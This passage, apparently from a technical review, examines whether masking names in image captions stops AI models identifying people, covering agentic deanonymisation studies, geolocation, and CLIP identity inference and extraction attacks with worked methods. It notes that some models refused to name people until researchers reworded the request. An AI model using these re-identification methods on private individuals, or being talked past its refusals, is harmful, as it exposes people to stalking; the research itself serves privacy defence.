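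A stranger could do this without a census. The school's website probably lists its chemistry teachers, and a photograph of the twins on a fundraising page would show which of the two women the caption describes. A colleague would recognise her from the caption at once.

Deleting a single detail may not help. Without the word "chemistry", the searcher has 80 teachers to consider instead of four, but few of the others will be women with twin daughters. Deleting the school's name would do more, because the searcher could no longer use the staff list. But the caption would still mention the race, and organizers publish race results. Google's 2018 rules would have removed much of this detail, but its newer rule would not.

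### How well models find people in text without names

Language models with web search can now go through staff lists and race results in minutes, a job that used to take a person hours. Lermen and colleagues tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, account handles and personal web pages, but left in employers and interests. An AI agent then searched the web for each person and correctly named 226 of the 338, or 67 percent. It named the wrong person 25 times and declined to answer in nearly all the other cases. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

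The team points out that these profiles are much easier than most, since people who link to their LinkedIn page are not hiding. It also tried the agent on people who had reason to expect some privacy: scientists whom Anthropic had interviewed about their use of AI. Anthropic had published the 125 transcripts with identifying details partly removed. The agent identified 9 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research and, by the team's own judgement, misidentified two more. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes an earlier attack that identified 6 of 24 by matching descriptions of projects to published papers. Nobody outside Anthropic can fully check either result, because the true identities are not public.

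For larger searches, Lermen and colleagues built a pipeline in which a language model turns each person's posts into a short profile, and embeddings are used to find the most similar candidates. A stronger model then compares the candidates and outputs a confidence level. The pipeline linked 45.1 percent of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile at 99 percent precision. An older method, adapted from an attack on anonymous film ratings, linked 0.1 percent.

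Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, avoided the problem of unknown identities by creating the interviews themselves. They took 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and collected facts from the web pages they had linked to. For each person, they had a language model write a conversation about AI at work, as long as a job interview. The text described employers instead of naming them, and the researchers removed every personal name. They then tested whether 15 combinations of models and settings could identify the speaker. Most combinations allowed up to ten web searches, and the researchers blocked results from the original forum.

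The best five named between 47 and 48 percent of the speakers. The fastest of these took 41 seconds per interview and the slowest 258. The models' confidence was also a fairly good indicator of whether they were right. For the six strongest setups with web search, 18 to 45 percent of all suggested names were correct, compared with 89 to 97 percent of those the model marked as high confidence. An attacker with thousands of texts could therefore keep the confident answers and ignore the rest.

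Without search, three models with freely available weights still named 15 to 28 percent of the speakers. With search switched on, Kimi K3 often put the right name in its first query and used the search only to check its guess. A vision-language model could likewise draw on the text its language model was trained on.

Wen and Li then tried several ways of protecting 143 of the interviews. They chose these from the ones at least one model had already solved, so the starting accuracy is high.

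| Treatment of the text | Speakers named, average over 12 setups |
|---|---|
| Personal names removed | 75.1% |
| Other named entities masked with Presidio as well | 62.0% |
| Masked with Presidio and paraphrased | 45.9% |
| Risky passages found by a trained model and removed | 35.1% |
| Identifying details replaced with false ones | 34.2% |

The top row is closest to what Google did with its captions, since it leaves out people's names and little else. Presidio's further masking changed only 0.42 percent of the characters, and Kimi K3 still named 85.3 percent of the speakers afterwards. A job, a project and a span of years can identify someone without containing a named entity, so a detector that looks for entities misses them.

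The two most effective treatments target the details that identify a particular speaker. Wen and Li trained a small language model on records of successful attacks, including the attackers' queries, to find risky passages. They used the list of facts behind each interview to plant false details. Several models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors and still gave the right name.

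How easy someone is to find depends on what is already on the web about them. Averaged over all setups, models confidently and correctly named 51 percent of the professors but only 6 percent of the actors. Wen and Li attribute the difference to professors having indexed, specific publications, while actors share each film with a large cast.

All of these figures come from people with a traceable presence online, and speakers in ordinary interviews are much harder to identify. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tried to identify the speakers in all 1,250 interviews in Anthropic's collection, which also covers professions outside science. They found verifiable evidence of the speaker's identity in 53, or about 4 percent.

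They used those 53 to test better ways of anonymising. After Presidio had masked the text, three attacking models still identified 26, 27 and 40 of the speakers. The team's own method first uses a web search to find which details could identify the speaker, then rewrites the text until a model can no longer infer those details, and finally fills the gaps with vaguer wording. With this method, the models identified between 0 and 7 speakers.

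That protection also removes information. In the team's test, a reader could still recover 95.6 percent of the facts about the speakers and their opinions with Presidio, and between 72 and 76 percent with the new method. The strictest method in the comparison, which adds random noise to the choice of each word, left nobody identifiable but also left no recoverable facts.

None of these experiments used image captions, so their success rates would not carry over directly. Wen and Li's speakers say about 800 words each, while a caption in Conceptual 12M has about 20. A caption that reads "PERSON at the beach" contains nothing a search engine could use to identify the person. But a developer who wants to protect the chemistry teacher still has to remove or blur the school and the race as well as her name. The sumo caption could similarly become "a politician watches a sumo tournament", which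 would still teach a model what sumo looks like. Having a language model rewrite 12 million captions this way would cost far more than running a name detector, but it is now feasible.

### What the picture gives away

Even after a developer rewrites the caption, most of the same details can remain in the photograph. In the teacher's case, the photograph might show a sweatshirt with the school's crest, the harbour, two girls of the same age and a race number pinned to her shirt. The number is the most dangerous because the published race results list it next to her name.

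*VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) sorts such clues using a scale from earlier research. The top level covers unique identifiers, such as a face. The second covers details that identify someone when linked to another source, such as the race number, and the third covers details that identify someone only in combination, such as the crest and the twins. The lowest level is harmless background.

*MultiPriv* tests whether models can make these connections. Sun and colleagues invented 40 people and gave each ten images and a written description, with details such as a face, a fingerprint, an address or a trip. The tasks include deciding whether two images belong to the same person, matching a text to a picture, and linking a face to a place and then to an identity. The team evaluated more than 50 models and gave the linking tasks to those that can handle several images at once.

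The best of them, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, scored 0.874 out of 1 on linking. A version with an eighth as many parameters, small enough for a good laptop, scored 0.871. GPT-5 scored only 0.459, mainly because it refused to answer nearly half of the questions. When it answered, it was right 91 percent of the time. These models are from 2025, and newer ones are probably better.

A high score on *MultiPriv* shows that a model can compile a profile of someone when it is given pieces of information that are known to fit together. A photograph from the web comes without the other nine images, and finding them is a large part of compiling a profile. *MultiPriv* also doesn't test whether a model can name a real stranger.

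*VeilLens* tests a single clue, the place, using real photographs. Jin and colleagues asked four models to locate 500 street scenes that a car's camera had recorded in 18 European cities. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two best, came within half a kilometre for 40.2 percent of the images and within ten kilometres for 74.4 percent. GPT-5.2 came within half a kilometre for 11.4 percent.

Blurring all the writing in the pictures did little to hide where they were taken. Gemini still placed 37.6 percent of them within half a kilometre, so it must have relied mostly on buildings, street layout and similar clues. Masking the obvious identifiers in the interviews likewise left most of the information in place.

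The researchers' own protection works on the clues themselves:

1. A vision-language model lists what could give the location away, such as a medieval gate that matches one in Bonn.
2. Other software finds the gate in the picture and outlines it.
3. An image generator paints something less distinctive in its place.
4. The first model looks at the result again and, if it can still infer the location, searches for clues that it missed.

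After this treatment, Gemini placed 14.6 percent of the images within half a kilometre of their true location. Simply asking an image generator, GPT-Image-2, to hide the location reduced that share to 17.4 percent, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on the full treatment. Even with the full treatment, Gemini placed 36.4 percent of the images within ten kilometres.

Street scenes taken from a car suit this kind of guessing because they are full of buildings. A portrait in front of a white wall would reveal much less. The method is also meant for people who want to edit a photograph before sharing it. Repainting a whole training set would alter much of what a model could learn about streets and buildings.

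Companions are another clue. If two people in a picture are evidently a couple and one of them is well known, the other is easy to find. Jin and colleagues tested whether models could guess such relationships, using 454 photographs in which human annotators had labelled pairs of people as friends, relatives, couples, colleagues and so on. Altering the faces of each pair reduced the models' accuracy by more than 92 percent. Posture and setting were still visible, which suggests that the models depended heavily on the faces.

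A place or a relationship can narrow down who someone is without naming them. In a fairly dense city, some 3,000 people might live within half a kilometre of a given point, an area of about 0.8 square kilometres. Knowing that someone lives in that area provides about 21 of the 33 bits needed to single out one person in the world. The remaining 12 have to come from other information, and a photograph taken in a street doesn't show that the person lives nearby. A photograph taken in someone's kitchen is more revealing, as is one that shows a school crest or a race number.

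The missing information can also come from other pictures of the same person. Suppose one masked caption gives a woman's school, another her choir and a third her home town, and each detail fits dozens of people. Once face-matching software has linked the three photographs, the details together can identify her, as in the chemistry teacher's case.

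## Testing whether a trained model can put a name to a face

A developer can test whether a trained model links names with faces by giving it photographs of people whose names the developer knows and seeing whether it picks the right names. Researchers call this an identity inference attack. In the main controlled experiment, CLIP models learned the link for about two thirds of people with ten named captions each, and for a quarter of people with only one. Nearly all published tests use celebrities, and models that had seen those celebrities' names in captions, so they measure the linking that masking has to prevent but not how well masking prevents it.

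### Running the test

Hintersdorf and colleagues designed the test for CLIP. The auditor doesn't need the model's internals, only a way to submit images and texts and read the scores:

1. Choose the people. Some should be members, whose photographs and names were in the training data, and some non-members, who show how often the test raises a false alarm.
2. Gather photographs of each person. They don't have to come from the training data, since the test is about the person and not a particular picture.
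3. Add decoy names from a similar background to the real one, so that the model can't find the right name by elimination.
4. Put every name into several caption templates, such as "a photo of X" or "X at a gala", and score every photograph against every caption.
5. For each template, take the name that wins on the most photographs.
6. Count the templates for which this is the real name. If the count reaches a threshold, conclude that the training data linked the name to the person.

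In symbols, the model's choice for photograph $x_m$ and template $p_n$ is

$$\hat{z}_{m,n} = \underset{z \in Z}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathrm{sim}(x_m,\ p_n \oplus z)$$

where $Z$ is the list of names, $p_n \oplus z$ is the template with a name filled in, and sim is CLIP's score for an image and a caption. If $z_n^*$ is the most frequent choice for template $n$, the person's total over $N$ templates is

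$$S = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[z_n^* = z_{real}]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the winning name is the real one and 0 otherwise. The auditor reports a match if $S$ is at least the threshold $t$.

Here is an invented example with five photographs of Ada Brook, three decoys and the template "a photo of X":

| Photograph | Ada Brook | Jane Holt | Clara Dunn | Ruth Marsh | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
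| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | Ada Brook |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 | Jane Holt |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.25 | Ada Brook |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.23 | Clara Dunn |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 | Ada Brook |

Brook wins three of the five, so this template counts. Suppose "X at a gala" gives Holt three votes and Brook two, so that template doesn't count. Suppose also that "a person named X" gives Brook two votes and each decoy one. That template counts because Brook has the most votes. Then $S$ is 2, and the auditor reports a match if the threshold is 1 or 2.

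Four names are far too few for a real audit. If the top name for each template were random, it would be Brook for at least one of the three templates with probability $1 - (3/4)^3$, or 58 percent. Hintersdorf and colleagues used 1,000 names, 21 templates, up to 30 photographs per person and a threshold of 1. With those numbers, the probability falls to $1 - 0.999^{21}$, or about 2 percent. This takes up to 630,000 scores per person, but the model has to encode each photograph and caption only once.

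### How many named captions it takes

Hintersdorf and colleagues based their controlled experiments on Google's Conceptual Captions, a dataset in which general words had already replaced names. From a set of 530 actors, they used face recognition to find the 200 who appeared least in the dataset's pictures. They added photographs of 100 of these actors, with captions that named them, and added none of the other 100. They then trained 18 CLIP models, using three image encoder designs and 75, 50, 25, 10, 5 or 1 image-caption pairs for each added person.

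They also tested existing models trained on LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million pairs from the web.

| Training data | Named pairs per person | Members detected |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions, 2.8 million pairs | 75 | over 95% |
| Conceptual Captions | 10 | about two in three |
| Conceptual Captions | 1 | 24.9% |
| LAION-400M, 400 million pairs | 25 to 50 | about three in five |

The figures for 10 pairs and 1 pair come from a model with a fairly small encoder, ViT-B/32. Training went through the dataset 50 times, so even the "single" pair appeared 50 times. Fewer passes would probably produce a weaker effect.

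The model needed more image-caption pairs to learn a person's name from the larger dataset, but those pairs were a much smaller share of the data. Ten pairs in Conceptual Captions are one in every 280,000. In LAION-400M, 25 to 50 pairs, or one in every 8 to 16 million, were enough for most of the people tested, so being a tiny share of a large dataset gives a person little protection.

In the runs with 75 pairs, the average false-positive rate stayed below 1.8 percent, or fewer than two of the 100 non-members, which is about what chance alone would produce. *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (2023) explains that a CLIP model that never trained on a person's data has no way to predict the right name, so a correct answer is very unlikely.

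The LAION-400M runs provide much weaker evidence on this point. All 507 actors with enough photographs had their names in the captions. The team also looked up 18 European actors and found only eight whose names were missing from the captions. None of the eight caused a false alarm, but with so few people the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 31 percent.

The controlled runs have a different weakness. Because Google had masked the names in the rest of the captions, the 100 added names were probably almost the only full names in the training data. A member's real name would then have been the only one on the list of 1,000 that the model had been trained on, and the model might have picked it for any photograph of an actor. The results for non-members don't rule this out, because their real names were as unfamiliar as the decoys. An auditor could check by using other members' names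 as decoys, or by testing each name against photographs of other people.

Tests with only celebrity names on the list suggest that most of the recognition is real. In *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) gave OpenAI's CLIP one photograph at a time and the names of 500 celebrities. CLIP picked the right name 88.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for random guessing. Two similar models, MetaCLIP and SigLIP, were right 70.1 and 47.0 percent of the time.

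### Recovering a name the auditor doesn't have

Identity extraction means querying a model to recover an unknown person's name from photographs. This is closer to what a stalker would want to do than identity inference, which starts from a known name. Webster and Furon (2025), in *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, tested extraction with about 8,000 people and a list of roughly a million other names, taken from Wikipedia's pages on living people.

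The attacker can't count how often the real name wins, so their method looks at how clearly the top name wins. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the winning rates of the top name and the runner-up, the method accepts the top name only when

$$\frac{f_1}{f_2} > t$$

and otherwise gives no answer. Wrong answers tended to come with several close competitors, often people who shared a first name or surname.

With a higher threshold, the method names fewer people and makes fewer mistakes. The table shows the share of people the method named at two levels of precision, for four models trained on LAION-2B, a dataset of about two billion image-text pairs.

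| Image encoder | Named at 99.5% precision | Named at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-G-14 | 32.5% | 47.4% |
| ViT-B-32 | 23.2% | 41.9% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 15.9% | 41.8% |
| ViT-H-14 | 0.65% | 38.6% |

At 99.5 percent precision, an attacker could recover a third of the identities from ViT-G-14 but almost none from ViT-H-14. A few confident mistakes are enough to keep ViT-H-14 below that threshold. It is still unsafe, because an attacker who can accept one wrong name in twenty gets nearly as many names from it as from the other models. An audit that reports only one precision level can therefore make an unsafe model look safe.

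These figures use every available photograph, an average of several hundred per person. With ten photographs per person, ViT-G-14 still identified 18.7 percent of people at the strict setting and 41.7 percent at the looser one.

Webster and Furon also repeated the original inference test with about 1,000 non-members instead of eight. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1 percent of non-members, the original settings detected 45 to 55 percent of members, depending on the model. At a false alarm rate of 0.25 percent, detection fell to 14 to 21 percent. Using far more decoys raised the best result at this lower false alarm rate to 36 percent.

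They think the shorter list caused false alarms for people with uncommon backgrounds. Hintersdorf and colleagues had recommended culturally similar decoy names, but made their own by combining popular American first names and surnames. A Korean name, for example, would stand out among them.

Some of the false alarms may also have been correct. Webster and Furon counted people as members only if their names appeared in more than ten captions, so the non-members could include people named in a few. People can also be wrongly counted as members, since a caption can name someone who isn't in the picture, or a namesake.

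In another experiment, Webster and Furon recovered some names without the list by training a language model to write captions that CLIP would score highly for one person's photographs. Over many attempts, the captions moved towards the right profession and then towards particular names. The right name appeared at least once for about 12 percent of 4,000 people. Names could also be recovered from some models trained on images with blurred faces (see the section on blurring).

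The task is easier when the right name is on the list. Rubab and colleagues removed half of the test subjects' names from their list and required CLIP to reject photographs of those people. When CLIP wrongly accepted 1 percent of these photographs, it correctly named 55.5 percent of the people still on the list. When it wrongly accepted 10 percent, it correctly named 83.7 percent.

Face-recognition systems store embeddings that contain no names. In their main experiment, Rubab and colleagues matched such embeddings to names using what CLIP had learned from captions. They used photographs of 350 people to fit one matrix that converts the embeddings into CLIP's, then converted the embeddings of other celebrities and used CLIP to rank the 500 names for each. The right name came first 61 and 63 percent of the time with two of the four face-recognition models they tried, and about 17 percent of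 the time with the other two. Someone with a leaked database of face embeddings could use this method to name the well-known people in it, provided that some public model had learned their names.

### Models that answer in words

Vision-language models can name people in photographs without being given a list of candidate names. Webster and Furon showed four of these models one photograph of each of 4,000 people and collected about ten guesses per person. GPT-4o's guesses included the right name for 52.5 percent of the people, Gemini 1.5 Pro's for 33.5 percent, Qwen2-72B's for 22.8 percent and Pixtral-12B's for 8.4 percent. Some of these models refuse direct requests to name people in photographs, but they complied when the researchers reworded the request.

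Most of the guesses were wrong, so an attacker would still have to find the right one. Webster and Furon did this by having a CLIP model choose among the guesses and 10,000 decoys. At 95 percent precision, this method still identified 22.3 percent of the people from GPT-4o's guesses. That figure also depends on CLIP, which may reject a correct guess if it never learned the person's face.

Those models date from 2024. The best recent evidence comes from *Mandela-Bench*, in which Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied whether models notice edits to famous photographs. In one test, they showed a model a public figure's face by itself and asked whether it was a particular person. On 40 recognisable faces, Kimi-K3 answered yes to the right name 87.5 percent of the time and to a wrong name of the same gender 10 percent of the time. Qwen3.6-27B answered yes to 82.5 percent of the right names and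 none of the wrong ones. Anyone can download and run either model.

GPT-5.6 answered no for 112 of 119 genuine faces, which Bao and colleagues interpret as a refusal to identify real people. The team also replaced the famous person's face with a synthetic one in 132 well-known photographs and asked the models who was in them. GPT-5.6 still named the famous person in 38.6 percent of cases, compared with 62.1 percent for Kimi-K3 and 68.2 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

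Since the face was gone, these names must have come from the rest of the picture. An auditor who uses famous photographs can therefore mistake memory of a scene for recognition of a face. Testing only isolated faces can miss recognition in a model like GPT-5.6, because a refusal doesn't show what the model has learned. To measure the link between face and name, an auditor should use unfamiliar photographs, compare tight crops with full pictures, and record refusals separately from wrong answers.

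Recognition also varies a lot between models. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) tested the 14-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 on four photographs each of five very famous people. The model named Barack Obama and Donald Trump every time, Cristiano Ronaldo once, and Lionel Messi and the singer J-Hope never. Two of its four guesses for Messi were Ronaldo. Low scores like these could come from filtered captions, a weak vision encoder or later training, and testing the finished model can't separate these causes. So a low score from a model trained on masked data doesn't by itself show that masking was responsible.

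Tests with free-text answers need a rule for how much misspelling to accept. *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (2026), a paper on age estimation, asked models for a person's name and accepted answers fewer than five single-letter changes away from the true name. This allows for missing accents, but it would also count "Tom Hanks" as a match for "Tom Hardy", which is only three changes away. Webster and Furon allowed one change, which is safer for short names.

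### Auditing with text alone

An outside auditor may not be allowed to hold photographs of the people concerned, or may not want to send them to a company that has never had them. Li, Cheng and Jia (2025), in *TUNI*, proposed testing CLIP models with names only. Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries*, describe a method of this kind in detail:

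1. Start from random noise and adjust it step by step until its embedding is as close as possible to the embedding of the name.
2. Repeat this from different noise, and measure how close the results get to the name and how much they differ from one another.
3. Do the same for 100 strings of gibberish, which stand in for names the model never saw.
4. If the results for the name are clearly unlike those for gibberish, conclude that the name was in the training data.

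A name from the training data should give closer and more consistent results. To make the adjustments, the auditor must calculate how each change to the input affects the score, which requires the model's weights. The method therefore works on downloadable models but not on those that a company offers only through a website or programming interface.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on 100 members and 100 non-members, with a setup based on that of Hintersdorf and colleagues. It was right 90 to 95 percent of the time on models with ResNet image encoders, an older design, but only 68 to 69 percent of the time on ViT-B/32. Most of the models in Webster and Furon's study belong to the same transformer family as ViT-B/32, so the lower figure may be the better guide to how the method would perform on them.

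It is also unclear whether the text-only method detects that a model has learned a face. On the ResNet-50 models, its accuracy was 92 percent when members had one photograph in the training data and 90 percent when they had 75, whereas detection in the photograph-based test rises steeply over that range. The text-only method may mostly be detecting that the model has seen the name. That would still help find names that a masking program missed, but it wouldn't show that the model can recognise anyone.

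False alarms matter more when few of the people tested are members. In another test, where members made up 10 percent, the method correctly flagged 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 3.2 percent of the others. At those rates, about a quarter of the people it flags were never in the data.

Cheng and colleagues ran the photograph-based test with only three photographs per person and found about 40 percent of the members. Hintersdorf and colleagues had found over 95 percent with 30 photographs and 75 training pairs. They saw little further gain beyond about 20 photographs, so roughly 20 is a reasonable target for an auditor.

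### Why celebrities are a poor sample

Researchers test on celebrities because they need many labelled photographs of each person and don't want to expose private individuals. But celebrities appear in far more captions than other people do. Rubab and colleagues measured the effect of this with Labeled Faces in the Wild, using the number of pictures of each person in the dataset as a rough indicator of how often that person appears online.

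| Pictures of the person in the set | CLIP picked the right name |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% |
| 2 to 3 | 28.7% |
| 4 to 10 | 39.4% |
| 11 to 50 | 51.3% |
| 51 or more | 87.1% |

An average over famous people mostly reflects the bottom rows. A schoolteacher with two captioned photographs on a local news site belongs nearer the top row, or above it, because even the people with one picture in this set had been in the news. The results for one and ten pairs are therefore more informative about private people than the headline rates.

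The early test sets were also narrow. Webster and Furon counted only 46 non-white people among the roughly 500 actors in the set Hintersdorf and colleagues used. About a quarter of the people in Webster and Furon's own set are non-white, but the people in it are also well known enough to have hundreds of photographs online.

How easily a model learns to name a person from their face also depends on how common the name is. A private person called John Smith shares the name with thousands of others, so a model trained on "John Smith" beside many different faces will have trouble linking the name to any one of them. A rare surname appears with fewer faces, which makes the link easier to learn. Name detectors also tend to miss rare surnames, so masking may give the least protection to the people whose names are easiest to learn. No published test has measured these two effects together.

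A developer could approximate a test on ordinary people without exposing strangers by using photographs from volunteers who agree to the test. The developer could also add invented people to the training data, each with a computer-generated face, a made-up name and a chosen number of captions. The developer would then know exactly which of those names the model had seen, which nobody can know for certain about a real person's name in a web-scale dataset.

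### What the tests show about masking

These experiments show how readily a model learns names that appear in its training captions. None of them shows masking failing, because the members were people whose names were in the captions. Even in the Conceptual Captions runs, the researchers had put the names back for exactly the people they tested.

The low rate of false alarms is encouraging for masking, because it suggests that a model rarely gives the right name to a face that was never named in its training data. CLIP still assigns a name to every photograph, so it will regularly give such a face the wrong name. That can also harm the person, but it doesn't reveal who they are.

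However, non-members differ from people whose captions have been masked. Hintersdorf and colleagues chose people whose faces were rare in the dataset, so the models were trained on few photographs of the non-members and none of their names. The published experiments don't include a third group of 100 people with 75 photographs each, whose names have been replaced with a token in the captions. If CLIP did no better than chance at naming them, that would be direct evidence that masking works for this kind of model. It probably would do no better, since it would have no other source for the names.

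The existing figures allow a rough estimate of what happens when a name detector misses some names. Without masking, the test detects over 95 percent of people who have 75 captions in a dataset the size of Conceptual Captions. A name detector with 95 percent recall would leave about four of those captions unmasked, so the detection rate would fall between the 25 percent for one pair and the 67 percent for ten. With 99 percent recall, nearly half of these people would have no named caption left, and the test would detect roughly 13 to 20 percent overall. These estimates assume that masked captions add nothing to the detection rate and that misses are independent, so they are too low for people whose names the detector misses repeatedly.

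Conceptual 12M is more than four times as large, so a model trained on it would probably need somewhat more named captions per person.

Hintersdorf and colleagues doubt that masking would fully prevent this kind of attack, because a model that learns a name probably learns other things about the person too. An auditor can test for this by replacing the list of names with descriptions, such as occupations, home towns, film roles or usernames. A model trained on masked captions might fail to choose "Ada Brook" but still match her face to "the mayor who opened Jordan Street library". With a vision-language model, the auditor should also ask for the name, because models tuned on anonymised captions can still name people (see the next section).

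## Why a model trained on masked captions can still name people

A vision-language model can name people in photographs even if its developers removed every name from the captions they masked. The name can come from a labelled photograph, a web page or a part of the model trained on other data. (It can also come from a caption where the detector missed it, as the section on detection explains.) The evidence for these routes differs a lot.

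| Route from photograph to name | Where the name comes from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Parts trained earlier on unmasked data | Captions in the earlier training set | Demonstrated with celebrities |
| A description that fits one person | Text that the language model has read | Argued, never tested from end to end |
| Face matching | A labelled photograph | Demonstrated, but not with encoders trained on masked captions |
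| Face search and web search | A web page | Demonstrated in part |

### Parts trained earlier on unmasked data

If developers mask names only in the captions used to connect a vision encoder to a language model, the encoder keeps whatever it learned from names in its own training captions.

In *The Phantom Menace*, Caldarella, Mancini and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in practice. They collected 25,000 photographs, 50 of each of 500 celebrities, and threw out 1,171 in which text-reading software found part of the celebrity's name. They gave the rest to five open models with 30 prompts, which were six wordings each of five requests ranging from "Describe the picture" to "Who is the celebrity in the picture?" They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the right name.

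According to the team, the tuning data of three of the models contained no personal names. For the other two, both versions of BLIP-2, about 2,000 of the 114 million tuning captions named one of 142 celebrities in the test. The table shows the percentage of pictures for which each model gave the right name. The last two columns show the results for the celebrity question with a new background.

| Model | Names in tuning data | "Describe the picture" | "Who is the person?" | "Who is the celebrity?" | On a landscape | On plain white |
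|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | none | 0.1 | 4.1 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | none | 0.4 | 7.1 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| PaliGemma | none | 1.1 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| BLIP-2 (FLAN-T5) | a few | 0.9 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| BLIP-2 (OPT) | a few | 1.4 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 4.5 |

The important result is that models whose tuning data had no names still named people. They did so about as often as the two BLIP-2 models, but this comparison can't show whether anonymising the tuning data made leaks rarer, because one named caption in 57,000 is very little and the models also differ in their encoders, language models and size.

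To change the background, the team used segmentation software to cut each person out of the picture, then pasted them onto a landscape or plain white. With the landscape, the rate of correct answers to the celebrity question fell by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points, which Caldarella and colleagues describe as a minimal effect. The drop looks bigger as a share of the original rate. The FLAN-T5 version of BLIP-2 lost nearly a third of its correct answers, while LLaVA-1.5 lost only 8 percent. The cut-outs also kept the person's clothes and hair, so a footballer's club colours would still have been visible.

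The study has no baseline for lucky guesses. Each celebrity appears in one of the 500 pictures, so a model whose answers had nothing to do with the picture would be right at most 0.2 percent of the time. But a model could do better than that without recognising anybody. Suppose it can sort people into 20 types by sex, age, ethnicity and style of dress, and always gives the same famous name for each type. If each name belongs to someone of that type in the test, the model would be right for 20 of the 500 pictures, or 4 percent.

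The models leaked a celebrity's name more often if it appears more often in LAION-5B, a public dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. Caldarella and colleagues take this as a sign that the knowledge comes from earlier training. It probably does, but a model that guesses famous names would produce a similar pattern. The leak rates also barely changed when the faces were pixelated (see the section on blurring), so some of the right answers must have come from something other than the faces. Counting how often each model gave a celebrity's name for pictures of other people would have helped separate recognition from guessing.

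### How the name gets through

Caldarella and colleagues were surprised that the ability survived, since further training often makes a model forget. LLaVA's developers kept its CLIP encoder frozen, so further training could not erase what the encoder had learned. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* reports nearly identical face-matching results for LLaVA-1.5's encoder and the original CLIP encoder. With a strict threshold, they matched 63.48 and 63.49 percent of same-person pairs, respectively, on tight crops. On wider crops their scores were identical.

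It is harder to explain how the language model turns the encoder's output into a name that was in none of the captions used to connect the two. Caldarella and colleagues leave this open. The projector between the encoder and the language model may learn, from ordinary captions about dogs and beaches, a general conversion that also works for faces. CLIP already places a famous face close to the person's name, so the conversion would only have to preserve that closeness.

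Rubab and colleagues provide some support for this idea, although they connected different models. Their matrix for converting a face-recognition model's embeddings into CLIP's is the solution to

$$W^* = \arg\min_W \sum_i \lVert (a_i - \mu_a)W - (c_i - \mu_c) \rVert^2$$

Here $a_i$ is the face-recognition embedding of photograph $i$, $c_i$ is CLIP's embedding of the same photograph, and $\mu_a$ and $\mu_c$ are the averages of the two kinds of embedding. The formula gives the matrix $W$ that brings the converted face-recognition embeddings as close as possible to CLIP's.

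This calculation uses no names, yet CLIP could still name people from the converted embeddings, as the section on testing describes. For one of the better face-recognition models, accuracy fell only from 61 to 49.5 percent when the list of names grew from 500 to 4,000. A matrix fitted on one set of portraits also worked almost equally well on another. So a conversion fitted without names can preserve a model's learned links between faces and names. The same may not hold for LLaVA, because it uses a language model instead of CLIP's text encoder.

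There is no known direct replication of the 2024 study. Other researchers have since found open models that name celebrities, as the section on testing describes, but they didn't establish whether the tuning data contained names. But an inherited encoder doesn't guarantee that a model can name people. In *VLMs Need Words*, the InternVL3.5 models failed on most celebrities at all three sizes tried, so the researchers left the family out of their main face test.

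The encoder's training data probably matters a lot. *MERLOT Reserve* (2022) describes a model trained on video and sound. When it had to pick celebrities' names from a list of 120, it did poorly for most of them, especially compared with CLIP. Before masking any other data, a developer who wants masking to work should therefore find out what the encoder was trained on.

### A description in place of the name

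Suppose a developer masks the captions for both the encoder and the connecting stage. The language model will still have read millions of web pages with names in them. A description could then link the face to the name:

1. The masked captions include "Mayor PERSON of Aldermouth opens Jordan Street library" and several others that mention the mayor of Aldermouth.
2. The vision part learns to connect Ada Brook's face with the words "mayor of Aldermouth".
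3. The language model has read on the council's website that Ada Brook is the mayor of Aldermouth.
4. A user uploads a new photograph of her and asks who it is. The model gets from the face to the office and from the office to the name.

If the model can't take both steps at once, the user can first ask what the person in the picture is known for, and then ask who the mayor of Aldermouth is.

Hintersdorf and colleagues suggested, without testing it, that a description could stand in for a masked name. This is only the first of these steps, and they didn't suggest that a language model would then supply the name.

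Some evidence supports the first half, from face to description. Hintersdorf and colleagues cite earlier work that found a unit in CLIP which responded to pictures of Jesus Christ and also to crosses and crowns of thorns, so CLIP connects a person with objects associated with him. *DP^2-VL* (2026) introduces a dataset for testing this kind of link in vision-language models. It covers seven everyday scenarios, with ten people in each and about 25 images per person. Researchers fine-tune a model on some of a person's images, then use the rest to test whether it recalls the person's affiliations.

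The linking tests by Sun and colleagues don't show whether models can do this, because the researchers gave the models the details. To do this, a model would have to remember them from training.

The second half is better established, since some language models in the interview experiments could name speakers without a web search.

The two halves also have to share the same description, which is difficult. A general word such as "actor" fits thousands of people, and a description that fits only one, such as "the mayor who opened Jordan Street library", may appear in a single caption, which gives the model little to learn from. The people most at risk are probably those with a title that is both unique and often repeated, such as mayors, team captains and heads of companies. Most of them are at least locally known. The chemistry teacher from the earlier example is less likely to be identified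 this way, because few captions would describe her in the same words.

Researchers could use invented people to test whether a model can link a face to a name through the person's job. They would train the model on these people's faces, with captions that mask each name but give a unique job, and include the names and jobs of only half the people in the language model's training text. If the model later named people in that half more often than the others, that would show it can make the link.

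### Matching a face to a labelled photograph

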